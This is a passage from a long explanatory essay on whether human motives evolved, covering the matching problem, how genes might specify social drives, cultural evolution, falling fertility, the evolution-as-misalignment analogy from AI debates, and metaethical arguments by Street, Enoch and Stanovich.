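The philosopher Subrena Smith thinks that this inference can never succeed because of what Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, calls the matching problem. Researchers would have to show that a mechanism in living people does the job for which selection favoured an ancestral mechanism, and that it does so because it descends from that mechanism, but minds do not fossilise. In a summary of the argument, ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), Smith adds that similar experiences could produce similar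 brains in each generation, without genes for that result. Smith also doubts that researchers can work out what mechanisms our ancestors had from the problems they faced, since avoiding predators, for example, could count as one problem or as dozens, depending on the description. Maung, in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, extends the objection to evolutionary explanations of mental disorders.

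*Is evolutionary psychology impossible*, ProSocial World's reply to Smith, points out that Smith accepts one explanation of this kind. Smith considers it highly plausible that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because all groups of mammals have it, and birds do too. Researchers can also compare species for psychological traits such as maternal care. The reply adds that scientists often accept the best available explanation without direct evidence for all of it, just as Smith does not ask to see the genes for blinking. But the reply grants that traits found only in humans, such as language, are harder to trace.

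The reply shows that such explanations are possible. Biologists have found mechanisms for recognising relatives in many species, and there is evidence that other primates use familiarity as one cue. Human ancestors therefore probably had a similar mechanism. Smith's objection is much stronger against proposed motives that have no counterpart in other animals.

### How can a genome specify a desire for status?

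The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole sequence fits in about 775 million bytes. According to a comment under the essay *The heritability of human values*, the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, listing them would take about 12.5 trillion bytes, or 16,000 times the size of the genome. The genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram of an adult brain. Genes influence how the brain grows and learns, and within-lifetime learning supplies most of the detail.

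Innate drives would still fit easily. The same commenter guesses that thousands of lines of simplified computer code could describe all of a person's innate reward circuitry. The difficulty is connecting a drive to a concept the brain has not learned yet.

The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever described this puzzle in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The desire for food that smells good is easy to explain, since genes could guide the growth of a connection between smell sensors and the neurons that signal reward. But people also care about their standing with others, which no sensor detects. The brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. Sutskever considered whether genes might attach the desire to a fixed place in the brain where this work usually happens. He rejected the idea because children who lose half of their brain to surgery still develop the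 usual regions, all in the remaining half. He knew of no good hypothesis for how genes produce this desire.

The AI researcher Alex Turner had drawn a stronger conclusion in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He argues that genes cannot build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, or thinking that someone else has higher status, because the brain has to learn these concepts and probably does not store them in predictable places. By contrast, an innate circuit could detect a cute face and trigger a reward, because the nerves from the eye arrive at predictable places. Turner first put the chance that evolution found a way to detect thoughts about other people at under 4%. After a discussion, he estimated an 8% chance that genes give access to several interesting mental events, and later lowered this to 3%.

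One commenter objected that an innate circuit only has to pick out a concept roughly, and only at the right time. Imprinting is the best-known example. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. This crude detector is enough to start the learning, though it can also lead goslings to follow a person. Imprinting shows how a motive can become attached to a learned concept without genes specifying the concept in full, but it does not identify the crude detector for status.

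Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a much more detailed answer. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts with random connections. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its innate circuits produce rewards and reactions such as alarm.

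Fear of spiders illustrates how an innate circuit and a learning subsystem could work together. The innate circuit responds to a crude pattern of skittering movement and triggers alarm. It also draws the person's attention to the spider, so the learning subsystem connects the alarm with spiders rather than with whatever the person was daydreaming about. Later, hearing that a spider is nearby is enough to cause alarm.

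Byrnes suggests that the wish for admiration could arise in four steps:

1. Innate circuits respond to faces, voices and ways of walking by producing a signal that another person is present.
2. Through learning, thoughts about absent people come to trigger the same signal.
3. The signal briefly draws attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is then probably an estimate of what the other person feels.
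4. If the other person is someone they like, and the estimated feeling is pleasant, the steering subsystem produces a reward.

This would make people want their friends to be happy. But the reward is strongest at moments such as eye contact, when those friends are often thinking about them. So people would come to want others to feel pleasure when thinking of them, which amounts to wanting to be liked and admired. The learning subsystem would then learn what wins admiration in their society, so no gene has to specify the concept of status.

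Byrnes is very confident about the division into two systems but calls the particular social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". Researchers have not yet identified the signal in the first step, although Byrnes suggests tracing the connections from the brainstem's face detector to find it. The proposal answers the claim that a genome could not produce a desire for status by showing one way it could, but it does not yet show that the desire arises this way.

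### Cultural evolution

Societies admire different skills, such as hunting in one and law in another, so genes cannot fully explain what people want. Cultural evolution is the change in a population's learned habits and values as people copy some more than others. A value can spread this way because admired people hold it, even if it doesn't help them have more children.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several theories that rely on this kind of learning instead of many specialised innate mechanisms. They include work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, and by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Reading shows that learning can produce a complex, useful skill that nearly everyone in some countries has, since reading is too recent to be an adaptation. The reply to Smith admits that people could mistake reading for an adaptation if they had forgotten that illiterate societies ever existed.

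Culture seems to influence even basic perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s, researchers tested it in 16 societies. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while the San foragers of the Kalahari did not see the illusion at all. One proposed explanation is that growing up among buildings with square corners creates the illusion. A motive that looks universal among students could likewise come from how they grew up.

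Culture does not always prevail, however. By custom, some families have raised children alongside their future spouses. Westermarck's idea predicts that such couples would find each other unattractive, and according to Lieberman and colleagues, they had fewer children and more divorce and infidelity. Yet many people learn to enjoy chilli peppers, which activate pain receptors. Cultural learning also needs dispositions that it did not create, such as tendencies to imitate others and care what they think. Often, genes probably supply a drive and culture supplies much of what it is directed at.

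### Which motives have strong evidence?

The evidence that a motive evolved is strongest for hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Newborns have these motives, other mammals share them, and researchers have traced many of the neural circuits involved. Comparisons with other mammals also strongly suggest that the motive to care for infants evolved, although child-rearing customs vary widely.

Hamilton's rule only partly explains why selection would favour helping relatives and avoiding sex with siblings, since the latter also reduces the risk of genetic disorders from inbreeding. Many animals distinguish relatives from others, and people respond to childhood cues of kinship even when they know who is actually related to them. But cultural rules usually also favour helping relatives and forbid sex between siblings. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*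 found that people's judgments of inbreeding closely matched the predictions of inclusive fitness theory, but could not establish whether those judgments came through cultural norms.

Status is a harder case, partly because people can get it in two ways. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich distinguish dominance, which comes from aggression and threats, from prestige, which comes from competence or from being able to benefit others. Many animals have dominance hierarchies, so comparisons with other species support an evolved drive for dominance, but they offer less support for an evolved drive for prestige. Nobody has confirmed a mechanism for either. Buller also argues that some of the evidence from mate choice reflects people pairing up with others of similar status, rather than a general preference for high-status partners.

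The evidence is weakest for narrow, specialised mechanisms, such as the preference Singh proposed for a particular waist-to-hip ratio. Cosmides's proposal that people have a dedicated mechanism for detecting cheats has received far more study, but researchers still dispute it because more general reasoning might explain the same results.

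## Do people in fact pursue the spread of their genes?

Some writers, such as Daniel Miessler in *Evolution as a Parasite* (2015), claim that "human goals and the goals of evolution are indistinguishable from each other". Miessler compares evolution to a parasite that needs to get inside a cat. The parasite makes the rats it infects find the smell of cat urine attractive, so that a cat eats them. In his view, people want to be attractive and powerful only because these desires are good for evolution, and they mistake the desires for their own.

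The comparison counts against the claim. An infected rat wants to get near a smell, and this desire helps the parasite spread. But the rat knows nothing about parasites and doesn't want the parasite to reproduce.

The psychologist Steven Pinker draws the same distinction for genes, writing in *Against Nature* that "people don't selfishly spread their genes; genes selfishly spread themselves". In his account, people pursue health, lovers, children and friends. In the terms Mayr used for the warbler, Miessler has mistaken an ultimate cause for a motive.

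Whether people pursue the spread of their genes depends on what the question means. It could be about what people aim at, how their behaviour affects the spread of their genes now that they live so differently from their ancestors, or how many copies of human genes exist.

### What people aim at

In the 1970s a common summary of sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution, was that people strive to spread their genes. Pinker calls this idea "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong", because people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy.

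One defence is that such behaviour helps a person's genes in some less obvious way. Celibate people, for example, might help their brothers and sisters raise larger families. Under Hamilton's rule, someone who forgoes having two children would have to enable full siblings to raise more than four extra ones. Pinker finds such explanations strained.

Other animals don't aim at spreading their genes either. The linguist Derek Bickerton contrasted birds that mate outside their pair, which he said usually aim to make babies, with human adulterers, who usually try to avoid conceiving. Pinker replies that the birds are only trying to mate, since they presumably don't know that mating produces babies.

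Humans know about genes, so they could have made spreading them a goal. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that they did not. In a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), he notes that people who could reason about genetic fitness kept eating and having sex for the same reasons as before, and that they invented condoms.

Soares also imagines trades that someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept. In one, a person gives up all enjoyment of scenery and art for a mechanism that better serves the same evolutionary function, such as leading them to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The trade also makes up for any loss of attractiveness to partners. In a harsher trade, the person dies, and something else uses their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Soares would refuse the first trade and expects readers to find the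 second abhorrent.

People might refuse such offers just because they are bizarre, but sperm donation is a real opportunity of the same kind. A man can have many genetic children this way without raising any of them, and even a limit of ten families per donor would allow far more children than most men have. A few donors have fathered hundreds. But most men never donate, and very few donate to spread their genes. Pinker mentions exceptions, including a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen. The lack of enthusiasm for egg donation is weaker evidence, because donating eggs involves hormone injections and a medical procedure.

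Many people do want children. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* reports on a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 people, in which most respondents considered two or three children ideal. A couple who stop after three healthy children usually have the family size they wanted. Someone trying to maximize copies of their genes would keep having children as long as the extra children were likely to survive and reproduce.

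### Contraception and falling birth rates

A drive can spread genes even if nobody has that aim, as hunger did for our ancestors. Whether it still does depends on present conditions, which contraception has changed a great deal. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) estimates that the number of people using modern contraceptive methods rose from 552 million in 1994 to 871 million in 2024. Nearly 78% of women aged 15 to 49 who want to avoid pregnancy now use such a method.

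Birth rates have fallen over a longer period. UN DESA's *World Fertility 2024* (2025) gives these world averages:

| Year | Births per woman |
|---|---|
| 1960s | about 5 |
| 1990 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 2.2 |
| 2050 (projected) | 2.1 |
| 2100 (projected) | 1.8 |

A population with low mortality needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. More than two-thirds of people live in countries below that rate. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, the rate is below 1.0. If that continued and nobody moved in or out, each generation would be less than half the size of the one before.

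The world's fertility rate may already be below replacement. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think this is likely as of 2026, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They disagree with the UN partly about the threshold. Fernández-Villaverde argues in AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* that the replacement level for the whole world is closer to 2.2 children per woman, because selective abortion and deaths among young women raise it in poorer countries. The UN's unrounded fertility figure for 2024 is only slightly higher, at 2.25, and Fernández-Villaverde doubts some of the UN's data. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the two economists expect the world's population to peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than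 the UN does.

*Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* notes that human fertility fell as living standards rose, even though biologists expect animals to reproduce more when resources become more abundant.

### Why would evolved drives lead to so few children?

The usual answer is evolutionary mismatch, which occurs when a trait that increased fitness in the conditions where it evolved no longer does so because those conditions have changed. Pinker points out that people lived as foragers in small bands for 99% of human existence. Before photography, any attractive body a person saw was real. Before effective contraception, postponing children was hard, and people could use wealth and status to have more and healthier children. Today, a person with the same desires may put off having children to get promoted.

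*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several versions of this idea. In the simplest, selection never shaped people to choose the best family size, and contraception separated sex from reproduction. Another holds that parents invest in skills, and that a labour market that rewards skills gives them no obvious point at which to stop. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* describes a related proposal about status. People with higher status once had more surviving children, so people evolved to pursue status for themselves and their children. In rich countries, wealthier parents now often have fewer children, but those children have higher status.

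Having fewer children probably doesn't lead to more descendants later. A couple with three children who each have two will have six grandchildren. An only child would need to have six children to match that, and high status today rarely leads to families of that size.

Contraception does not fully explain falling birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and found that the trend common to all of them peaked in 1978. Marginal Revolution interprets that peak as a delayed effect of birth control. But the economists attribute today's decline to separate trends within countries, and conclude that none of the commonly cited causes fits the pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to remain childless.

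It is also unclear how much desires have changed. *Assessing Trends in the Desire to Avoid Pregnancy* found that the share of women who want to delay or stop having children rose by only 0.3 percentage points per decade. This suggests that women mostly became better able to act on a wish they already had. However, the share was already above 70% in most places, which left little room for it to rise. The share can also stay the same while desires change, because it counts a woman who wants to stop after two children the same as one who wants to stop after six. Other studies show that the number of children people consider ideal has fallen.

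The writer Kaj Sotala doubts that contraception broke a link that had held until then. Some hunter-gatherers limited their families by infanticide or neglect, and foragers generally had smaller families than farmers, for whom children were useful workers. The desire for sex was also never enough to spread people's genes, because a baby soon dies if nobody wants to look after it. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things and still do. A critic replied that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, since the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. Selection would therefore have had much less chance to shape how people use an easy and safe way to avoid births. Sotala's history shows that small families are not new, but it gives no reason to think that having an average of one child helps people spread their genes.

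Other evolved drives still work fairly well. Hunger and thirst keep people alive, fear keeps them away from cliffs, and in rich countries very few people die before they are old enough to have children. Parents still feed and protect their children for many years. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 78% of people either had children or wanted them. So mismatch has affected the number of births much more than it has affected survival or parental care.

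### Is selection now favouring a wish for children?

If genes influence how many children people have, natural selection could partly reverse low fertility. The relevant measure is heritability, which *The Biodemography of Fertility* defines as the fraction of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share fewer of their genes.

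Estimates of the genetic influence on reproduction vary widely. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* cites estimates of up to 40 to 50% for women's number of children and age at first birth. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* gives 25 to 50% for reproduction, and cites a genome search that found 12 locations linked to the timing and number of children. But twin studies leave out people without siblings, and they assume that identical twins grow up in no more similar environments than fraternal twins do. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* gives a preferred estimate of about 15%, from a study of the intervals between births that controlled for outside influences.

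To see why the heritability figure matters, suppose five women have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 children. The women average two children each, but the average child has a mother who had three, because larger families contribute more of the children. Suppose the same is true of the fathers. In the simplest model, heritability is the fraction of this one-child difference that carries over to the next generation. If nothing else changed, the ten children would average 2.15 children of their own with a heritability of 15%, and 2.4 with a heritability of 40%.

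World fertility fell from about 5 children per woman to 2.2 in two or three generations, a much bigger change than either of these and in the opposite direction. Genes don't change that fast, so changes in how people live must account for nearly all of the fall.

Birth control can also weaken selection. If each of the five women had exactly two children, the difference in the example would be zero, whatever the heritability. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues that birth control increased differences in family size while only some people used it, then reduced the opportunity for selection as it became widespread.

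Where differences remain, wanting children should matter more than it used to, since a strong sex drive now leads less reliably to births. Some evidence suggests that the wish for children is partly heritable. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* cites earlier work that found genetic influences on reproductive desires. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that researchers most often attribute the genetic part of the link between parents' and children's family sizes to an inherited disposition to have children. Inherited differences in the ability to conceive seem to play only a minor role.

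The genes behind this wish aren't necessarily becoming more common. The evidence of recent selection is mainly about when people have children. Twin and family studies suggest that during the twentieth century selection favoured women who had their first child younger. A stronger wish for children could produce that pattern, but so could leaving school earlier or using contraception less carefully. Selection is also slow to measure. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* explains that young people who postpone children look childless in a survey, while a survey of older people misses those who have died. Researchers therefore usually count the children of women over 45 and men over 55, so the data describe choices that people made decades ago.

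Groups with high birth rates may pass on their values more than any distinctive genes, and their children can adopt the habits of the society around them. Selection for wanting children is plausible but probably slow, and nobody yet knows how strong it is.

### Does population growth count as success?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges humans by the number of copies of their genes and says they score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. The score is for the species, so it doesn't matter to Cannell that many individuals have no children or never think about their genes. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. However, 79% of the increase up to 2054 will come from the large number of young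 people already alive, so continued growth is not a sign of high fertility now.

Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, there should be ruins from intelligent species that died out this way, and nobody has found any. The lack of ruins is weak evidence, because human-level intelligence may have arisen only once on Earth.

Critics in the comments on Cannell's essay replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. One described a gene that helps its carriers relative to others but harms everyone. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 carry such a gene and all reproduce asexually. Crowding by the carriers lowers everyone's expected offspring from 1 to 0.8, but the gene gives its carriers 10% more than that, or 0.88. The next generation has 440 carriers and 400 non-carriers. The gene's share has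 risen from 50% to 52.4%, even though the number of carriers has fallen by 60. A gene like this can take over a population and then drive it to extinction.

Cannell thinks a gene's share of the population is a poor measure of its success, because a gene that cut a species from a million individuals to ten, all of them carriers, would have a perfect score. Cannell also argues that selection among groups and whole species works against such genes. The critics accept that this happens but think selection within species is far stronger. They also accuse Cannell of calling whatever evolution happened to produce its objective.

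The critics are right about how selection works. When farming and medicine make a population grow, the number of copies of nearly every human gene rises, so growth alone does not show which versions selection favours. Cannell is right that humans have become extraordinarily numerous, and population size is a reasonable measure of whether intelligence has so far been bad for the species. But it does not show what people are trying to do. As one commenter observed, cattle outweigh humans in total body mass because people breed them for food, and this does not show that cattle are trying to spread their genes.

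### Is fitness an objective at all?

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) reviews the debate about AI to which Soares, Sotala and Cannell contributed, but Sotala's main objection is about biology. Sotala argues that selection acts on traits, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

In Sotala's example, a breeder likes pale moths. One gene affects their colour, and each moth has two copies of it. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of the pale version, 48 have one of each and 16 have two of the dark version. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If every breeding moth contributes equally, the pale version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder was selecting for pale moths, and the fitness figures measure how strong that selection was. It would be strange to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness,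 even though the pale version had the higher fitness. The arithmetic would be identical if birds had removed the same moths.

Selection can also reverse direction. In England, factory soot gave dark peppered moths better camouflage than pale ones, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to the pale ones. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote. Once every surviving neighbour has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that make only the antidote. When the toxin has disappeared, selection favours bacteria that make neither, and then the toxin becomes useful again. Sotala concludes that selection gave humans many separate desires, for sex, children, art and much else, and that there was never a single target for people to miss.

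One critic accepted that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand but thought the argument still held without it. The argument requires only that selection favoured drives that led to reproduction in the conditions of the time, and that the same drives now have different results. Sotala agrees with this version and rejects only the stronger claim that human behaviour is now completely at odds with what selection favoured.

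The shorthand is harmless when it compares the number of children a person has with the number they could have had, since that comparison does not assume evolution has a goal. It misleads when it suggests that people have disobeyed an instruction, because natural selection involves no instructions.

Critics still disagree about how far people's behaviour has moved, and the answer depends on what it is compared with. Sotala compares people today with their ancestors and finds much the same desires. Modern readers can still understand what motivates the characters in *Gilgamesh*, and most people still have or want children. Another critic compares what people do now with what they could do if they cared only about their genes. A man who could father 200 children through sperm banks but has two passes up a hundredfold increase in offspring, and almost no men regret this.

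## Does the evolutionary origin of a motive give a reason to follow it?

Calling a motive grounded in evolution can mean that natural selection explains it or that its origin justifies acting on it, and the two claims are easy to confuse. Someone who feels jealous, or feels they owe more to a cousin than to a stranger, can ask whether to act on the feeling. It seems relevant that ancestors who felt this way left more descendants, but some philosophers take that history as support for the motive and others as a reason to distrust it.

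### What an organ is for

The argument that a motive's evolutionary origin gives a reason to follow it starts from biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition in 1973 that captures this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports it this way: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts exist today because they pump blood, and they would still exist if they pumped it silently.

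An etiological account of function holds that a thing's function depends on the causes that produced it. Ruth Millikan tied this idea to natural selection, and her definition, quoted in Millum's *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (2006), covers two cases. A sparrow's mottled feathers have the function of camouflage because they are copies of earlier feathers that hid sparrows from predators, and they exist partly for that reason. A sparrow's nest isn't a copy in this sense, but it has the function of protecting chicks because selection favoured the nest-building behaviour that produces it. A thing can also have a function it rarely performs. Fertilising an egg is the function of sperm, even though most sperm never do it.

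Robert Cummins offers a rival account, which defines a part's function as its contribution to something the whole system can do, whatever the part's history. Another objection is that William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin published, so people can evidently identify functions without knowing about selection. Millikan answers that the selection-based definition is meant for a technical term in modern biology and need not match what Harvey had in mind.

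### From an organ's function to a person's purpose

Selection favoured hearts that pump, hunger, fear and parental love because they helped bodies pass on genes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, William FitzPatrick accepts that, on the etiological account, an organism is therefore organised, roughly, towards passing on its genes at least as well as its rivals do, and towards its own welfare only where that helps it do so.

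This can sound as if a person's purpose in life is to copy genes. But "purpose" here describes how people's traits came about. It doesn't describe what people aim at, which is mostly other things, and it doesn't tell them what they should aim at. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morals often pass from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. The gap is easy to see when the argument is written out:

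1. People have the traits they have because those traits helped their ancestors pass on genes.
2. So the function of those traits is to pass on genes.
3. So people ought to pass on their genes.

The second line follows from the first by the definition of function. The third introduces an "ought" that does not follow from the first two. The argument needs a further premise, such as "people ought to do whatever selection favoured their traits for doing", which is hard to believe. Male lions that take over a pride tend to kill cubs they did not father, and this tendency is probably an adaptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that if men had a similar tendency for similar reasons, this would be no argument for acting on it.

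Some philosophers reply that a thing's function does imply what it ought to do. Arthur Prior held that if a man is a sea captain, it follows that he ought to carry out a captain's duties. *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology* extends this to organs, arguing that a heart ought to circulate blood and isn't doing what it ought during a heart attack. This is a fair use of "ought", but it only states a standard for hearts. In the same sense, a tapeworm's hooks ought to grip the gut, and blunt hooks are defective, but the host has no reason to want them sharper. Patients care whether their hearts meet the standard because they want to live.

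Philippa Foot tried to build morality on standards of this kind. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that people depend on one another's promises, so a person who breaks them is defective in much the same way as a worker bee without a sting. Foot did not define function by evolutionary history. Millum argues that she should have, and works out the consequences. Deer could be faster, but they would use more stored energy and take longer to grow, so selection favors an intermediate speed. Honesty also has disadvantages. The person who leaves the most descendants probably keeps promises to friends and business partners, but breaks them to strangers when nobody will find out. If "good" meant "functioning as selected", we could fault people for being kind to strangers. Millum concludes that moral goodness must be something else.

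Foot's defenders can avoid this result by rejecting the etiological account. Parisa Moosavi, for example, bases a part's function on how it helps maintain the organism. But then the standard comes from the organism's flourishing, and the history of gene copying no longer supports it.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The gap between "is" and "ought" also means that a motive's evolutionary origin is no reason to reject it. Parental love spread because it helped to spread genes, but this is no reason for parents to love their children less. A deeper worry is whether people with an evolved conscience could recognise moral truth at all. Darwin raised a version of this worry in 1871, when he wrote that if people lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

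In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street used this kind of worry to argue against realism about value. Realists hold that some things are good, bad or worth doing regardless of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. On this view, cruelty could be wrong even if everybody approved of it and no amount of thought would change their minds.

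Street's first premise is that selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to help the person who did it. Creatures who thought a favour was a reason to harm that person would have left few descendants. On Street's account, selection acted on cruder inclinations rather than on finished judgements. A chimpanzee's pull towards helping another that has groomed it is one such inclination, and human judgements developed from inclinations like it. She admits that this account is partly speculative, and her argument assumes that it is roughly right.

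Realists then have to explain how selection is related to the truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then selection pushed our values around the way wind and tide push a boat bound for Bermuda. Our values could still match those truths by luck, but so many sets of values are possible that most of ours are probably wrong. Realists who take this option must accept either an astonishing coincidence or scepticism about nearly everything they value.

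Street argues that if selection distorted all of people's value judgements, careful reasoning could not correct them. People can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which would also be distorted.

The other option is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value, just as it favoured those who could recognise predators. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that the "adaptive link" account is a better scientific hypothesis. On the adaptive link account, people who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, so more of the children lived. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true. It also covers judgements that many people now reject, such as the view that outsiders deserve worse treatment, because favouring one's own group directed help towards relatives and people likely to return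 it. If that view is false, the tracking account can't explain it as the recognition of a truth.

Street concludes that realism is mistaken and that people can keep their values. Suppose that what is valuable for a person depends on which of their judgements would survive testing against all the others. Selection helped shape people's starting attitudes, and value would depend on those attitudes, so the match between them would be no coincidence. People can still be wrong on this view. For example, someone who looks down on outsiders may find that this attitude conflicts with almost everything else they believe.

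### How realists reply

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers an explanation of how our beliefs about value could match the truths about value without claiming that our ancestors detected those truths. Two clocks can agree because the same person set them, although neither affects the other. Enoch argues that survival connects our beliefs with the truths in a similar way. Enoch assumes that survival is good. Selection favoured judgements that led people to promote survival, so on that assumption those judgements tend to recommend things that are good. For example, parents who thought they should feed their children kept them alive, and if it is good for children to live, the parents were right.

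Critics object that the assumption that survival is good is itself a value judgement, which selection would have given us whether or not it was true. Enoch's side can answer that people cannot check any basic faculty without relying on it. They have to look at things, for example, to find out whether their eyesight is reliable. But the comparison with eyesight is imperfect, which helps Street. A biologist has to assume that there were predators to explain why seeing them helped our ancestors, but can explain why valuing survival helped them without assuming that survival is good. So Enoch shows that realists can explain the match between our values and the truth if they rely on their own value judgements, which is more than Street allowed. This explanation gives little help to someone who already doubts that our values are true.

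FitzPatrick disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that selection has thoroughly shaped our values. People understand quantum field theory with brains that evolved for very different tasks, and they may have reasoned their way to moral truths too. Some have concluded that humans should stop having children altogether, which is hard to explain by selection. The remark about contaminated tools doesn't settle this, since it rests on the assumption that the contamination reached everything.

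Others defend tracking. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to it fail. According to Sterelny and Fraser, moral facts are facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it, so ancestors with true moral beliefs could deal with one another more successfully. They call this at most a partial vindication. Replying to a similar proposal by the philosopher David Copp, Street argues that such a theory of moral truth seems plausible to us because it appeals to the intuitions whose reliability is in doubt.

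Showing that realism is true might not settle how to live. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that someone could know all the facts about what they ought to do and still face the question of what to do.

### Rebelling against the genes

Dawkins ended *The Selfish Gene* by claiming that people can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich builds on this claim. He accepts that people exist because their bodies were good vehicles for copying genes, but urges them to define their own goals.

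Stanovich explains how a vehicle could develop separate interests by comparing animals with machines. A bacterium's genes may fix its response to each situation, much as a driver controls a car. Engineers cannot steer a vehicle on Mars this way because their signals take too long to arrive, so they give it general goals and some ability to work things out. Large, long-lived animals are more like the Mars vehicle, and their general goals can lead them to behave in ways that don't spread their genes. Contraception is the obvious human example. In *Two-Track Minds*, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa (2004) uses it to sum up the message of Stanovich's book, which is that being rational often means going against nature.

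Stanovich thinks people should override only some of their gut feelings. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery. This gut feeling is right, but he feels guilty because he has been taught that helping a slave escape is wrong. Stanovich classes such lessons as memes, Dawkins's word for ideas and habits that spread as people copy them from one another, and thinks people should question them too.

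But the aims people use to question their evolved motives may also have evolved. If the wish for health or fairness did, then someone who rebels against an evolved motive seems only to be letting another one overrule it. Stanovich concedes that people can't judge their aims from a neutral position. They have to use some of their aims to revise the rest, and work gradually towards a set that fits together. This is enough for most purposes. A couple who use contraception so that they can look after two children properly are acting on parental love, which evolved, and they still leave fewer copies of their genes than they could. The objection does refute anyone who claims to judge their motives from entirely outside their evolutionary history.

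The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in a review also titled *The Robot's Rebellion*, asks why anyone should side with the vehicle. A person could just as rationally put the whole ecosystem first, or the long-term survival of human genes, or great science and literature. Blackmore also thinks there is no inner self that could rebel. Her first objection is harder for Stanovich to answer, because it repeats Hume's point. What is good for a person can differ from what spreads that person's genes, but it doesn't follow that the person should come first. Stanovich needs the further premise that people's lives matter. Most readers will grant it, but it doesn't come from biology. The word "tyranny" obscures the need for this premise by suggesting that genes are oppressors, when they have no wishes to defy.

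### What the history is still good for

Someone who thinks people should respect their evolved motives can use the copying account as evidence about human needs. If the desire for company is an old adaptation, then a way of life that requires solitude will probably make most people miserable. The reason against that way of life is the misery, which would count just as much if the desire had some other origin. The American Scholar's *Purpose-Driven Life* makes a related point about meaning, that a purpose can be real even if it didn't exist before the creatures who have it. Emotions evolved because they led to better decisions, but satisfying them then became a purpose in its own right.

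Street can give the evolutionary account a larger role, because she thinks value depends on attitudes that selection helped to shape. But her view also implies that Darwin's imagined bees might be right, by their own standards, to kill their brothers. FitzPatrick suggests that truly rational bees would start to question the practice, but Street's view doesn't guarantee that they would give it up.

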